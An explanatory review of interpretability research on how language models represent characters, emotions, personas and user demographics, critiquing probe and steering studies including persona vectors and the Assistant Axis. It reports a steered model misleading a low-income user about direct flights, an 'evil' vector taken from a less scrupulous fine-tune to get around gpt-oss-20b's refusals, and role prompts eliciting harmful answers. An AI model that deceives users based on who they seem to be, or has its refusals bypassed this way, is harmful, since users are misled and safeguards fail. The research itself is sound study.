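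Two versions of one prompt showed some carry-over from earlier text. The user says things in their marriage have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both. Over those shared words, the early layers showed almost no difference between the versions, while the late layers kept a small one. The difference became large at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

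Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to find a direction that showed a character's emotion at every token, whether or not that emotion mattered at that moment. They used 15 emotions and five kinds of text, each with a preamble describing the character's emotional state. They pooled the activations from the character's turns, trained one logistic regression to classify the emotion, and held out 10% of the data for testing. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

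| Kind of text | What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | speaks in keeping with the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hidden | displays a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Neutral topic | talks about something unrelated | 38.6% |
| Story writing | tells a story about people with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussing others | talks about someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe appears to succeed, but strangely, it did better when the character was hiding their mood than when they expressed it. We would expect the opposite if it had found the character's mood.

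One possible explanation is that the wording revealed the emotion. In four of the five conditions, a model wrote the character's lines after being told the emotion. It may have written slightly different sentences for a furious character acting calm than for a frightened one acting calm, and a probe can learn these differences. A classifier given only the spoken lines would show how well the words alone predict the emotion.

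In the neutral-topic condition, by contrast, the dialogues already existed and the model wrote only the preamble. The wording of the dialogues could therefore reveal little or nothing about the emotion, and accuracy fell to 38.6%.

That is still nearly six times the rate for guessing, and it is the most informative result in the table. Information from the preamble must have reached the activations over the character's speech. But because the preamble states the emotion explicitly, attention may have copied the word forward without the model representing a mood.

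Sofroniew and colleagues distrusted the probe for another reason. Its readings were very low throughout a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably overfitted to peculiarities of the training dialogues. That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because few ordinary documents begin by stating what a character secretly feels. A fairer test would use new scripts that begin this way but have a different format and a different writer.

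They suggest that a lasting mood, if one exists in the model, may be nonlinear or may stay at earlier positions until attention retrieves it. For Colin, those positions would be the words of the opening note.

For each of the 210 possible pairs of real and displayed emotions, the researchers built 100 dialogues in which a character hid the real emotion. They then computed a vector for each real emotion from that character's turns. In other texts, the vector for hidden anger was active on denials such as "I am not angry". Steering had a similar effect. In one scenario, a friend offers help to David, who is grieving for his grandmother. Without steering, the model had David say that he felt lost, but the vector for hidden sadness changed his reply to "I'm fine. I just need to be alone."

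Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors. They seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion, and they have very little similarity to the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The vectors for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret.

This could be a problem for the context-to-speech map. Suppose one note describes Colin as irritated and open about it, and another describes him as irritated but polite. His speech vector would contain irritation in the first case and deflection in the second. A matrix can only add the contributions of "irritated" and "polite", but deflection depends on their combination. The map could still work if the model had already combined the two when it processed the note, so that the context vector contained something like "hides his irritation".

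### The colon before a line

The last token of the speaker cue is usually a colon. At that position the model has processed everything before the new line but none of the line itself, so it is a convenient place to look for information the model has already computed for that line.

Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user is sure that his chest pains are nothing to worry about. They measured the emotion vectors at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the user's punctuation. The sample is small, but the tone of the reply seems to be largely present in the activations before its first word.

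In 2026 an independent researcher used the same position to study television characters. The blog post *Watching The Office with Qwen-14B* describes running a fairly small open model, with 14 billion parameters, over the scripts of the American version of *The Office*, one episode at a time. For each character, the researcher averaged the activations over all the words the character speaks and, separately, over the colons after the character's name. The post was not peer reviewed, and the effects it reports are small.

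The first attempt used the whole cue, name included, and the characters were most distinct at layer 0. That result was trivial, since at layer 0 the model has not yet done anything beyond looking up the vectors for the names. The researcher then kept only the colon, which is the same token for everybody, and measured how distinct the characters were with a ratio:

ratio = mean cosine for the same character in different episodes / mean cosine for different characters

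A ratio of 1 would mean that Dwight in one episode is no more similar to Dwight in another than he is to Pam. To find out how much the model relied on its memory of a famous show, the researcher also replaced the characters' names, both in the cues and in the dialogue, and ran everything again. The approximate ratios at the colon were:

| Layer | Original names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.035 | 1.03 |
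| 23 | 1.05 | 1.025 |

When the names changed, about half of the excess over 1 disappeared at layer 23, but most of it remained at layer 11. The researcher tentatively suggests that layer 11 marks who is about to speak, while layer 23 adds information about Michael or Dwight from the model's training.

The drop at layer 23 suggests that memory played a part. The effect that remains after the names are swapped is harder to interpret, because each character apparently kept one new name throughout the series. If Dwight is always "Marcus", attention can copy that name to the colon after it in every episode, and the activations at those colons would be similar even if the model had learned nothing else about him. Giving each character a new name in each episode, the usual control, would rule out this explanation.

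The ratios are also very close to 1. A ratio of 1.05 could mean an average similarity of 0.945 within characters and 0.90 between them. The difference between 1.03 and 1.025 is too small to show which layer matters more.

When the researcher plotted the first two principal components at layer 23, the characters formed visible clusters at the colon but overlapped considerably on spoken text, where these components covered only about 20% of the variance. This is partly because the colon is the same in every line, while the spoken words vary. The activations over speech may still contain as much information about the character, since two components can miss much of what a trained probe would find. After the name swap, the clusters at the colon stayed tight at layer 11 but mostly dissolved at layer 23.

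The researcher also divided each episode into thirds. The ratio was lowest in the first third, when the model had seen the fewest lines, which gives some support to the idea that the model learns about the characters from the script. The ratio was slightly higher in the middle third than in the last, so the characters did not keep becoming more distinct as context grew.

The researcher also steered the model with vectors from the renamed scripts, each computed as one character's average activation at the colon minus the average for the others. With the prompt "I would say my favourite animal is", 3 of the 50 unsteered completions printed in the post mentioned a cat, compared with 18 of the 50 steered with the vector for the character renamed "Diana". The vector clearly changed what the model wrote, but this does not show that the completions reflect the character. A second language model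 summarised them, and the researcher acknowledges having picked the more interesting examples. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since it might also change the choice of animal.

The researcher could test the same vectors better by mixing the steered and unsteered completions and asking people who know the show which character each set came from, rather than by reading the completions for signs of personality.

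## Probes for a speaker's identity and traits

The blog post on *The Office* compared characters' activations by cosine similarity and found that Dwight's in one episode were barely more similar to Dwight's in another than to Pam's. The activations may still identify him, because a probe trained with his name as the label can succeed even when cosine similarity shows almost no difference. But the probe's success is weak evidence of this if the prompt already reveals the label or if the test data is too similar to the training data.

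### Thirty personas and four decoders

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 personas by hand, which differed in formality, expertise, emotion and field. Three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each played every persona in four 15-turn conversations on each of five topics, including a hobby and financial advice, for a total of 600 conversations per model. The researchers stored the activation at the last token before each reply.

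They tried to recover the persona from this activation with four decoders. A linear probe chose among the 30 personas by logistic regression. A nearest-neighbour classifier found the ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and let them vote, giving closer ones more weight. The other two decoders held the same vote after reducing each activation to ten numbers. One of them took its ten directions from the linear probe. If the rows of P are the probe's 30 weight vectors, the decomposition

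P = UΣVᵀ

ranks directions by how much the probe relies on them, and the decoder keeps the first ten columns of V. The other used the first ten principal components. At the deepest layer tested, the scores were:

| Decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine vote, whole activation | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine vote, ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
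| Cosine vote, ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

These scores are AUROCs for each persona against the other 29, averaged over personas. Shuffled labels gave 0.500. AUROC is not accuracy, so a probe that scores 0.733 could still often rank the wrong persona first among the 30.

The study trained its probes on half of the conversations and tested them on the other half. It kept each conversation whole, so no test turn came from a training conversation. But both halves contained every persona on every topic, so the scores do not show whether a probe that recognises a persona discussing hobbies would also recognise it discussing money. Training on four topics and testing on the fifth would show this.

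The system prompt also states the persona, and the model can attend to it before every reply. A program that compared system prompts would identify all 30 personas without error. The high score for Llama shows that the model carries this information forward to the start of its reply. The lower scores for Qwen and Mistral are perhaps more surprising, since the probe recovers only part of the information that the prompt provides in full.

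Sun and colleagues also trained probes to classify the personas' emotions into five categories. These scored 0.976, 0.766 and 0.815, close to the scores for the 30 individual personas. Because the test had no held-out personas, these probes may only be identifying individual personas.

### How cosine similarity can miss a speaker

Suppose activations had only two entries, with the topic of a line in the first and its speaker in the second. Four lines from the bicycle shop might then be:

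- Ruth on wheels: (10, 1)
- Ruth on the bus: (−10, 1)
- Colin on wheels: (10, −1)
- Colin on the bus: (−10, −1)

Each vector has a squared length of 101, so the cosines are easy to compute:

cos(Ruth on wheels, Colin on wheels) = (100 − 1) / 101 ≈ 0.98

cos(Ruth on wheels, Ruth on the bus) = (−100 + 1) / 101 ≈ −0.98

Ruth's line about wheels is most similar to Colin's line about wheels. If we assign each line the speaker of its nearest neighbour, all four answers are wrong. A linear probe with w = (0, 1) gets all four right because it ignores the first entry. The first principal component is the topic, which has a variance of 100 compared with 1 for the speaker, so keeping only that component removes the speaker. Keeping only the probe's direction leaves 1 for Ruth and −1 for Colin, and cosine similarity then separates the two speakers perfectly.

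Deleting the first principal component would solve the problem in the example. But when Sun and colleagues deleted up to 25 leading components from real activations, the cosine vote did not improve. Subtracting the average activation made almost no difference either. The variation that hides the persona is probably spread over many directions, and the probe learns to ignore most of them.

How much the projection helps also depends on the data. For the sentiment of single sentences, projecting onto the probe's directions changed the score by between −0.063 and +0.013, so cosine similarity alone lost little. For personas, the gains in the table come from data pooled across all turns. At the first turn alone, the projection changed the score by −0.005 for Qwen and −0.003 for Mistral, and the changes at turn 15 were within 0.02 of these. Sun and colleagues point out that single turns give smaller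 samples. With half of the 600 conversations used for training, a single turn provides only about ten examples per persona, which may be too few to find good directions. Differences between early and late turns might also partly explain why cosine similarity does worse on the pooled data.

When the researchers used one fixed set of directions for every turn, the persona became harder to recover from Llama and Mistral as the conversation went on. Llama's score fell from 0.942 at the first turn to 0.871 at the fifteenth, and Mistral's fell from 0.734 to 0.675, while Qwen's stayed at 0.643. A speech vector from late in a conversation may therefore contain less information about the character than one from the start.

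The two-dimensional example also shows that a context-to-speech map can get the speaker wrong and still have a high cosine similarity. If the map predicted Colin's vector for Ruth's line about wheels, the cosine between the predicted and true vectors would be 0.98. A better test is whether the predicted vector is closer to the right character's speech than to another character's speech on the same topic.

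### The Big Five in 406 characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) measured the Big Five personality traits in 406 characters from novels, films, games and television. This standard set of traits consists of extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness.

Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each character, with ten items for each trait. It rated its agreement with each statement and gave a short explanation. For example, it strongly agreed with a statement about feeling little concern for others when playing Logan Roy of *Succession*, but disagreed when playing Tony Soprano. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became the character's description.

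Next, they gave Llama a prompt that told it to respond consistently with a description, followed by one of ten instructions. Some instructions, such as describing a difficult decision, left room for personality, while others, such as naming the three primary colours, left very little. At every layer they stored the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average activation over the prompt and the average activation over the reply. The prompt average is roughly a context vector, and the reply average is a speech vector.

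To fit a direction for a trait, they first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. They then used ordinary least squares on the averages:

s = w·a + b

Here a is the average activation for characters with score s. Frising and Balcells say that averaging removed individual differences and gave steadier directions. However, ten items on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals, so each regression fits at most 41 averages, while an activation in this model has 8,192 entries. Without a penalty on large weights, a good fit alone would therefore show nothing, and they report no test on held-out characters.

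Their main evidence comes from adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low scores on each trait. They prompted Llama to answer in keeping with an adjective and projected the activation at the last token onto the trait's direction. The directions separated the high and low adjectives cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers, so they generalised from paragraphs of self-description to single words. But the prompt contained the adjective, which revealed the label. A sentence encoder fitted to the same descriptions might separate the same adjectives equally well.

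The descriptions also reveal the traits, since each explanation justifies one of the ratings that make up the score, and they influence how the character talks. In sample outputs from a smaller Llama model, one of Tony Soprano's explanations contains "doin'", and his reply about primary colours ends with "you'll be askin' me what the alphabet is". A probe that reads activations averaged over such a reply could pick up spelling that the model copied from the description.

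When Frising and Balcells gave ChatGPT-5 the descriptions of Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley with the names removed, it identified both characters on its first guess, with a stated confidence of 95%. Llama may also have identified them and used information about the shows from its training data.

The trait scores also have problems. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, warn that small changes in a questionnaire's wording can shift a model's scores substantially. Tony's explanations also contradict each other, since he is uneasy around people he doesn't know well in one and "a people person" in another. The website that supplied the characters also provides an empirical baseline for them, so a future study could use trait scores that did not come from Llama.

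At layer 18, the direction for a trait in the prompt was reasonably similar to the direction for the same trait in the reply, while directions for different traits overlapped little. This is encouraging for the context-to-speech map, because if a trait such as agreeableness has nearly the same direction in both places, a matrix could carry it from context to speech with little change. However, replies that reuse the description's words would also produce some of this similarity.

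### Steering against a description

Frising and Balcells then added the extraversion directions to Llama's activations. They gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that best described it. Its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as they increased the strength of the direction from the prompt average. The direction from the reply average worked less reliably.

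The direction from the last token mostly failed. Its effect levelled off at a split of about 60 to 40, even though last-token directions had separated the adjectives very well. Five of the ten statements had also appeared in the original questionnaire, so this was a fairly easy test.

When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Frising and Balcells conclude that instructions in natural language take precedence over steering. But the result could also be due to where they steered, since they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while the model can attend to the description at every later token. Steering at every token of the reply would be a fairer test, as would using descriptions of introverts.

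Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers. The researchers judged these by reading them, not by measuring them numerically, and they note that personality may be hard to see in a reply to a dissatisfied customer. There is therefore better evidence for using the directions to read traits stated in a prompt than for using them to produce those traits.

### Probes for the user

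In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They showed the predictions to users beside the chat.

The researchers could not find suitable chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 chats. A typical prompt stated that the user was male and asked for a conversation that reflected this. After the user's last message, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is", replacing "gender" when testing another attribute, and trained a *reading probe* on the final token. For steering, they trained a *control probe* on the last token of the user's message, without the added words.

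| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's agreement with the labels | 88% | 93% | not reported | 95% |
| Accuracy of reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success with reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success with control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the quality of the conversations, and its agreement with the labels also serves as a text-only baseline. The reading probe scores only one or two points higher on gender and socioeconomic status. It scores ten points higher on age, but most of GPT-4's disagreements with the age labels were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The probe had trained on thousands of conversations from the same generators, so it could learn the boundaries they used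 between those groups.

The researchers held out 20% of the conversations. Each conversation has its own imagined user, so this split holds out users, but not topics or the models that wrote the conversations. If those models tended to give older users questions about retirement, the probe could succeed by detecting that topic.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up more than the raw text, because its accuracy generally rises from earlier to later layers. But the reading probe for an attribute always uses the same final word, whose starting vector contains nothing about the user. Accuracy had to rise as attention brought information to that position, whether the model had inferred the user's age or only copied the word "retirement".

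The steering results are more convincing. For each of 30 questions per attribute, the researchers steered the model towards two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its intended user. The control probes steered the model better than the reading probes but were slightly less accurate, so again the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. In one case, the model first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after being steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

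Nineteen people then tried the dashboard, and after six turns its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A program that always answered "adult, female, college-educated" would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were aged between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

The dashboard's mistakes were sometimes informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. The probe misidentified his gender but apparently reflected what the model was acting on. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports linear directions for user attributes in several other open models.

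### A new user in the same chat

An independent researcher used 600 of the age conversations to train similar probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, and tested what happens when a different person takes over the conversation. Each test conversation had two messages from a user in one age group, followed by three from a user in another. In one version, the first user announces the change, for example by saying that a parent is taking over. In the other, the new user starts typing without notice. The test set had 48 conversations, four for each ordered pair of age groups.

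When the change was announced, the probe at layer 20 switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two more turns on average, depending on the new group. If the model keeps an estimate of the user's age, it updates that estimate quickly.

However, the topic changes along with the user. In one conversation, a child asks about a teddy bear, and the next message requests a memo about project deadlines. A probe that responds only to the latest topic would also switch at once. Separating the effect of the user from that of the topic would require conversations in which the new user continues the old topic.

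The probe detected changes to an adolescent speaker fastest, with no delay in either version. This may be due to the scoring, which counted a change as detected the first time the probe gave the new age group. In one switch from a child to an adult, the probe gave "adolescent" for some time. If it tends to give "adolescent" in uncertain cases, it will appear to detect adolescents immediately.

When the researcher asked the model for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. The probes could recover a distinction that was missing from the model's answers. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labels from the same set of conversations, while the model was given only a question.

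### Stated and implied demographics

One way to deal with revealing words is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using prompts in which the user states their demographics outright. They report that the same probes could predict demographics when the prompt contained only implicit cues (names and occupations). The probes cannot have relied on explicit words in these prompts, but they may still have relied on stereotypes about an occupation, which a text-only program could also learn.

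*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trains separate probes on explicit mentions of race or ethnicity and on indirect cues such as language and country. The two kinds of probe identify sets of neurons that only partly overlap. The indirect probe for White patients was strongly associated with Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in that dataset. A probe can therefore be accurate on its own data even if it has learned something quite different from what its label describes.

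Results may also depend on which cue a study uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier chats and explicit labels, and reports that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested stereotypical cues in controlled synthetic conversations, which let researchers change a cue deliberately.

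Topic is probably the most serious confound for these probes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses regressions to predict models' answers from features of the preceding conversation. For a Gemma model answering questions about benefits, the average standardised coefficient was 3.10 for topic features and 0.15 for demographic ones. These figures concern answers rather than activations, but they suggest that a model may seem to respond to a user's demographics when it is mostly responding to the topic.

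*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* describes a probe for detecting whether a prompt subtly presents demographic information as relevant to a decision. The researchers tested it on prompts from a different text generator than the one that produced the training prompts, a control that would suit user probes well. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts and 0.71 to 0.72 for frozen sentence embeddings, so it recovered information that word counts missed.

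### Personality in conversations between people

In most of these studies, a language model wrote the dialogues, so the probe may have learned how models portray a kind of person. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) tested personality probes on conversations between real people in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The dataset includes the participants' Big Five scores.

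Jaipersaud and colleagues trained a separate probe for each trait on Llama 3.2 3B, using about 100 dialogues generated by GPT-4o for each level, high and low. They then applied the probes to the person being persuaded. The people, the writers and the style of conversation all differed from the training data, which makes this a much harder test than a random split of synthetic chats. The personality scores also came from outside the dialogue, so nobody could have been prompted to display them.

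The probes predicted extraversion slightly better than two prompted models did, but they were worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness. No method was best overall. The researchers point out that a short conversation about charity may contain very little evidence of whether somebody is introverted.

They turned the probe's output into a score from 1 to 5 with the formula

score = 1 + 4 · P(high)

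P(high) is the probe's confidence that the trait is high, not a measure of how high the trait is. If Ruth is only slightly more extraverted than average but makes this obvious, the probe could output a P(high) near 1 and give her a 5.

The researchers compared the scores with the human ones using mean squared error. Errors were lower for agreeableness than for extraversion, and they suggest that agreeableness may be easier to see in the text. The participants may also have differed less in agreeableness, in which case giving everyone the average score would have produced a low error too. Reporting the error of that constant guess would help show whether this explains the result.

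The readings also changed a lot within a conversation. In one example, the agreeableness reading dropped sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. In another, the neuroticism reading was highest in turns where the person said they were unwilling to donate. A personality trait should not change because somebody asks a question, so the probes may partly be measuring how cooperative the latest turn sounds.

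## Directions and features for the roles a model plays

Training a personality probe requires a label for every speaker in the data. Researchers can avoid collecting these labels by having one chat model play two contrasting roles. For example, the model might answer twenty questions as a patient shopkeeper and then as an impatient one. Because the questions are the same, subtracting one role's average activation from the other's gives a direction related to patience. Researchers can also compare hundreds of roles, or thousands of sparse autoencoder features, without deciding beforehand which differences to look for.

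### From a trait description to a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the patient-and-impatient comparison in *Persona Vectors*. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused their pipeline, which works as follows:

1. A strong language model reads a short description of a trait. It writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
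2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of the answers and take the difference of means, v, between the answers with the trait and those without it.

4. They steer the model with v on the remaining questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. They keep the vector from the layer that works best.

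The result, v, is a *persona vector*, the difference between two groups of speech vectors. These count as speech vectors because the model produced every token in the average while playing a part.

The two groups of answers also differ in wording. Patient answers may be longer and contain more phrases like "take your time". *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) warns that directions found by contrasting texts can retain those texts' patterns of vocabulary and grammar. The vector may also reflect the instruction itself, because the model can attend to the system prompt while it answers. Researchers could check for this by running the finished answers through the model again without the system prompt. Any difference that disappears must have come from the instruction.

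The method also requires the model to play the role. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, because it refused to write the examples. They extracted the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil rose as high as 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so the scores varied widely. Even when the vector worked, refusals sometimes reappeared in the model's written reasoning.

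### Adding and subtracting traits

A character has more than one trait. If Ruth is outgoing and impatient, we would like to know whether adding the persona vectors for those two traits produces both at once.

Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the Big Five traits. They scored the model's answers as they changed the steering strength α. Four of the vectors show how much the effect varied:

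| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability, so steering did not raise its score. Steering at any strength hardly made it self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

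They then combined vectors and tested the model on scenarios adapted from a Big Five questionnaire. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On a separate benchmark, steering Llama 3 8B with single vectors scored 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. Prompting the model with a generated description of the trait scored 9.43, so steering gave only slightly better control.

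Zeng and colleagues tested composition more systematically, with less tidy results. They first sorted 53 traits by how two models responded to steering. They called a trait *natural* if the model scored at least 70 on it without steering and gained little from the vector, and *steerable* if the model scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of 19 general traits, including sarcasm and impoliteness, were steerable, and the other three were natural.

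They then steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 traits, using the maximum strength for both vectors. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed above 50 and lost at most 20 points compared with steering with each trait alone. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
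|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. This may be true, but the evidence is thinner than the number of pairs suggests, because the 51 pairs that include a natural trait all use the same three. Some of the collapses may also have little to do with the traits. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles gives a vector 41% longer than either one, and a large enough push in any direction can damage a model's output. The study did not test random vectors of matching length, which would have shown how much damage to expect from a push of that size.

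The strength of steering probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Ma and colleagues show that persona vectors should combine almost additively if a trait's score responds linearly to small changes in the activation. Two vectors at maximum strength may push the activation well outside the range where the response is linear. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steers along a curved surface estimated from about 2,000 personas instead of along a straight line.

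### 275 roles and the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared many roles, rather than starting from chosen traits, to see how a model's characters differ overall and where the Assistant lies among them.

With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under all five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. For the Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

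Models do not always take on a role completely, so Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the responses into three groups: those where the model fully played the role, those where it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI, and those where it did not play the role. They discarded the last group and computed a separate *role vector* for each of the other two that had at least ten responses, so "robot" could produce two vectors. Each role vector is the average middle-layer activation over the response tokens in one group, which makes it a speech vector averaged over many answers.

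They subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |

These are small numbers for activations with thousands of entries, but averaging over so many responses removes most of the variation between individual answers. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects each response's content and syntax.

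The roles' positions along the first component, which runs from ghost to evaluator, correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), with swarm and hive at one end and teenager and procrastinator at the other, but was different in Gemma. The default Assistant was only 3% of the full range from one end of the first component, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

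This led Lu and colleagues to define the *Assistant Axis* as a difference of means:

a = mean(h in Assistant responses) − mean(role vectors with the role fully played)

Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The axis might partly measure writing style, since a bard answers in verse and a consultant in bullet points. A further experiment suggests that a response's position on the axis also depends heavily on the type of request. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in long conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They converted each user message into a vector with a separate text encoder and used it to predict where the next response would fall on the Assistant Axis. The user's message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model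 close to the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

This resembles the emotion readings in Claude, which followed the immediate words more than any lasting mood. A response's position on the axis may reflect what the user asked for as much as who is answering. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare different personas' responses to the same message at the same point in the same conversation.

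The Assistant Axis may also exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-play responses through its base model, the version before post-training. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Part of this similarity must arise because both models processed the same responses. Steering gives better evidence, since base models steered along the Assistant Axis completed "My job is to" more often with supportive work such as therapy or consulting, and less often with a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from characters the model could already represent.

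### What happens along the Assistant Axis

To see whether the axis affects role-play, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that models usually play while identifying as an AI, such as lawyer and debugger. They steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions like "Who are you?" All three models became more likely to drop the Assistant's identity. When Qwen was prompted as an economist, its answer without steering named Alibaba as its developer, but its answer with steering gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. With still stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This may show what lies at the far end of the axis, or it may just be how these models write when steered too strongly.

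Steering models towards the Assistant made harmful answers less common. The test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt telling the model to play somebody who would answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Steered models mostly still engaged with the question but turned the answer towards something harmless.

Constant steering also changes responses that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the activation falls below a threshold τ along the axis:

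h(capped) = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises h·v to 5. If h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping eight layers of Qwen or sixteen of Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The layers and threshold came from a search scored on these same tests, so the result may be slightly inflated.

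These experiments show that the direction influences whether a model behaves like the Assistant, but not that it distinguishes one character from another equally well. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant along this direction, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers.

### Where personas diverge

Studies differ on which layers make personas distinct. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, defined personas by their characteristics, values and beliefs. Across several models, they found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Even there, the activations for some ethical views, such as moral nihilism and utilitarianism, overlapped, while those for conservatism and liberalism were more distinct.

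*Steering at the Source* (2026) tracks the direction of persona vectors from layer to layer and finds one sharp change, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, after which the direction stays stable. Llama has 32 layers, so a persona's direction can settle slightly before the halfway point.

The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The directions for two personas may be stable by layer 14 but still close together, and then move further apart in later layers. The best layer for steering differs from both. Zeng and colleagues most often got their largest effects at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A researcher looking for a character's speech vector would do better to test several layers than to rely on any of these numbers.

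### Features of the Assistant, four personas and a story

Averages can show that two roles are similar, but not which parts of their activations they share. Danilov and colleagues looked for these parts with sparse autoencoders, decomposing the activations of Gemma-3-4B-IT at layers 9, 17 and 22 (of 34) into about 65,000 features per layer.

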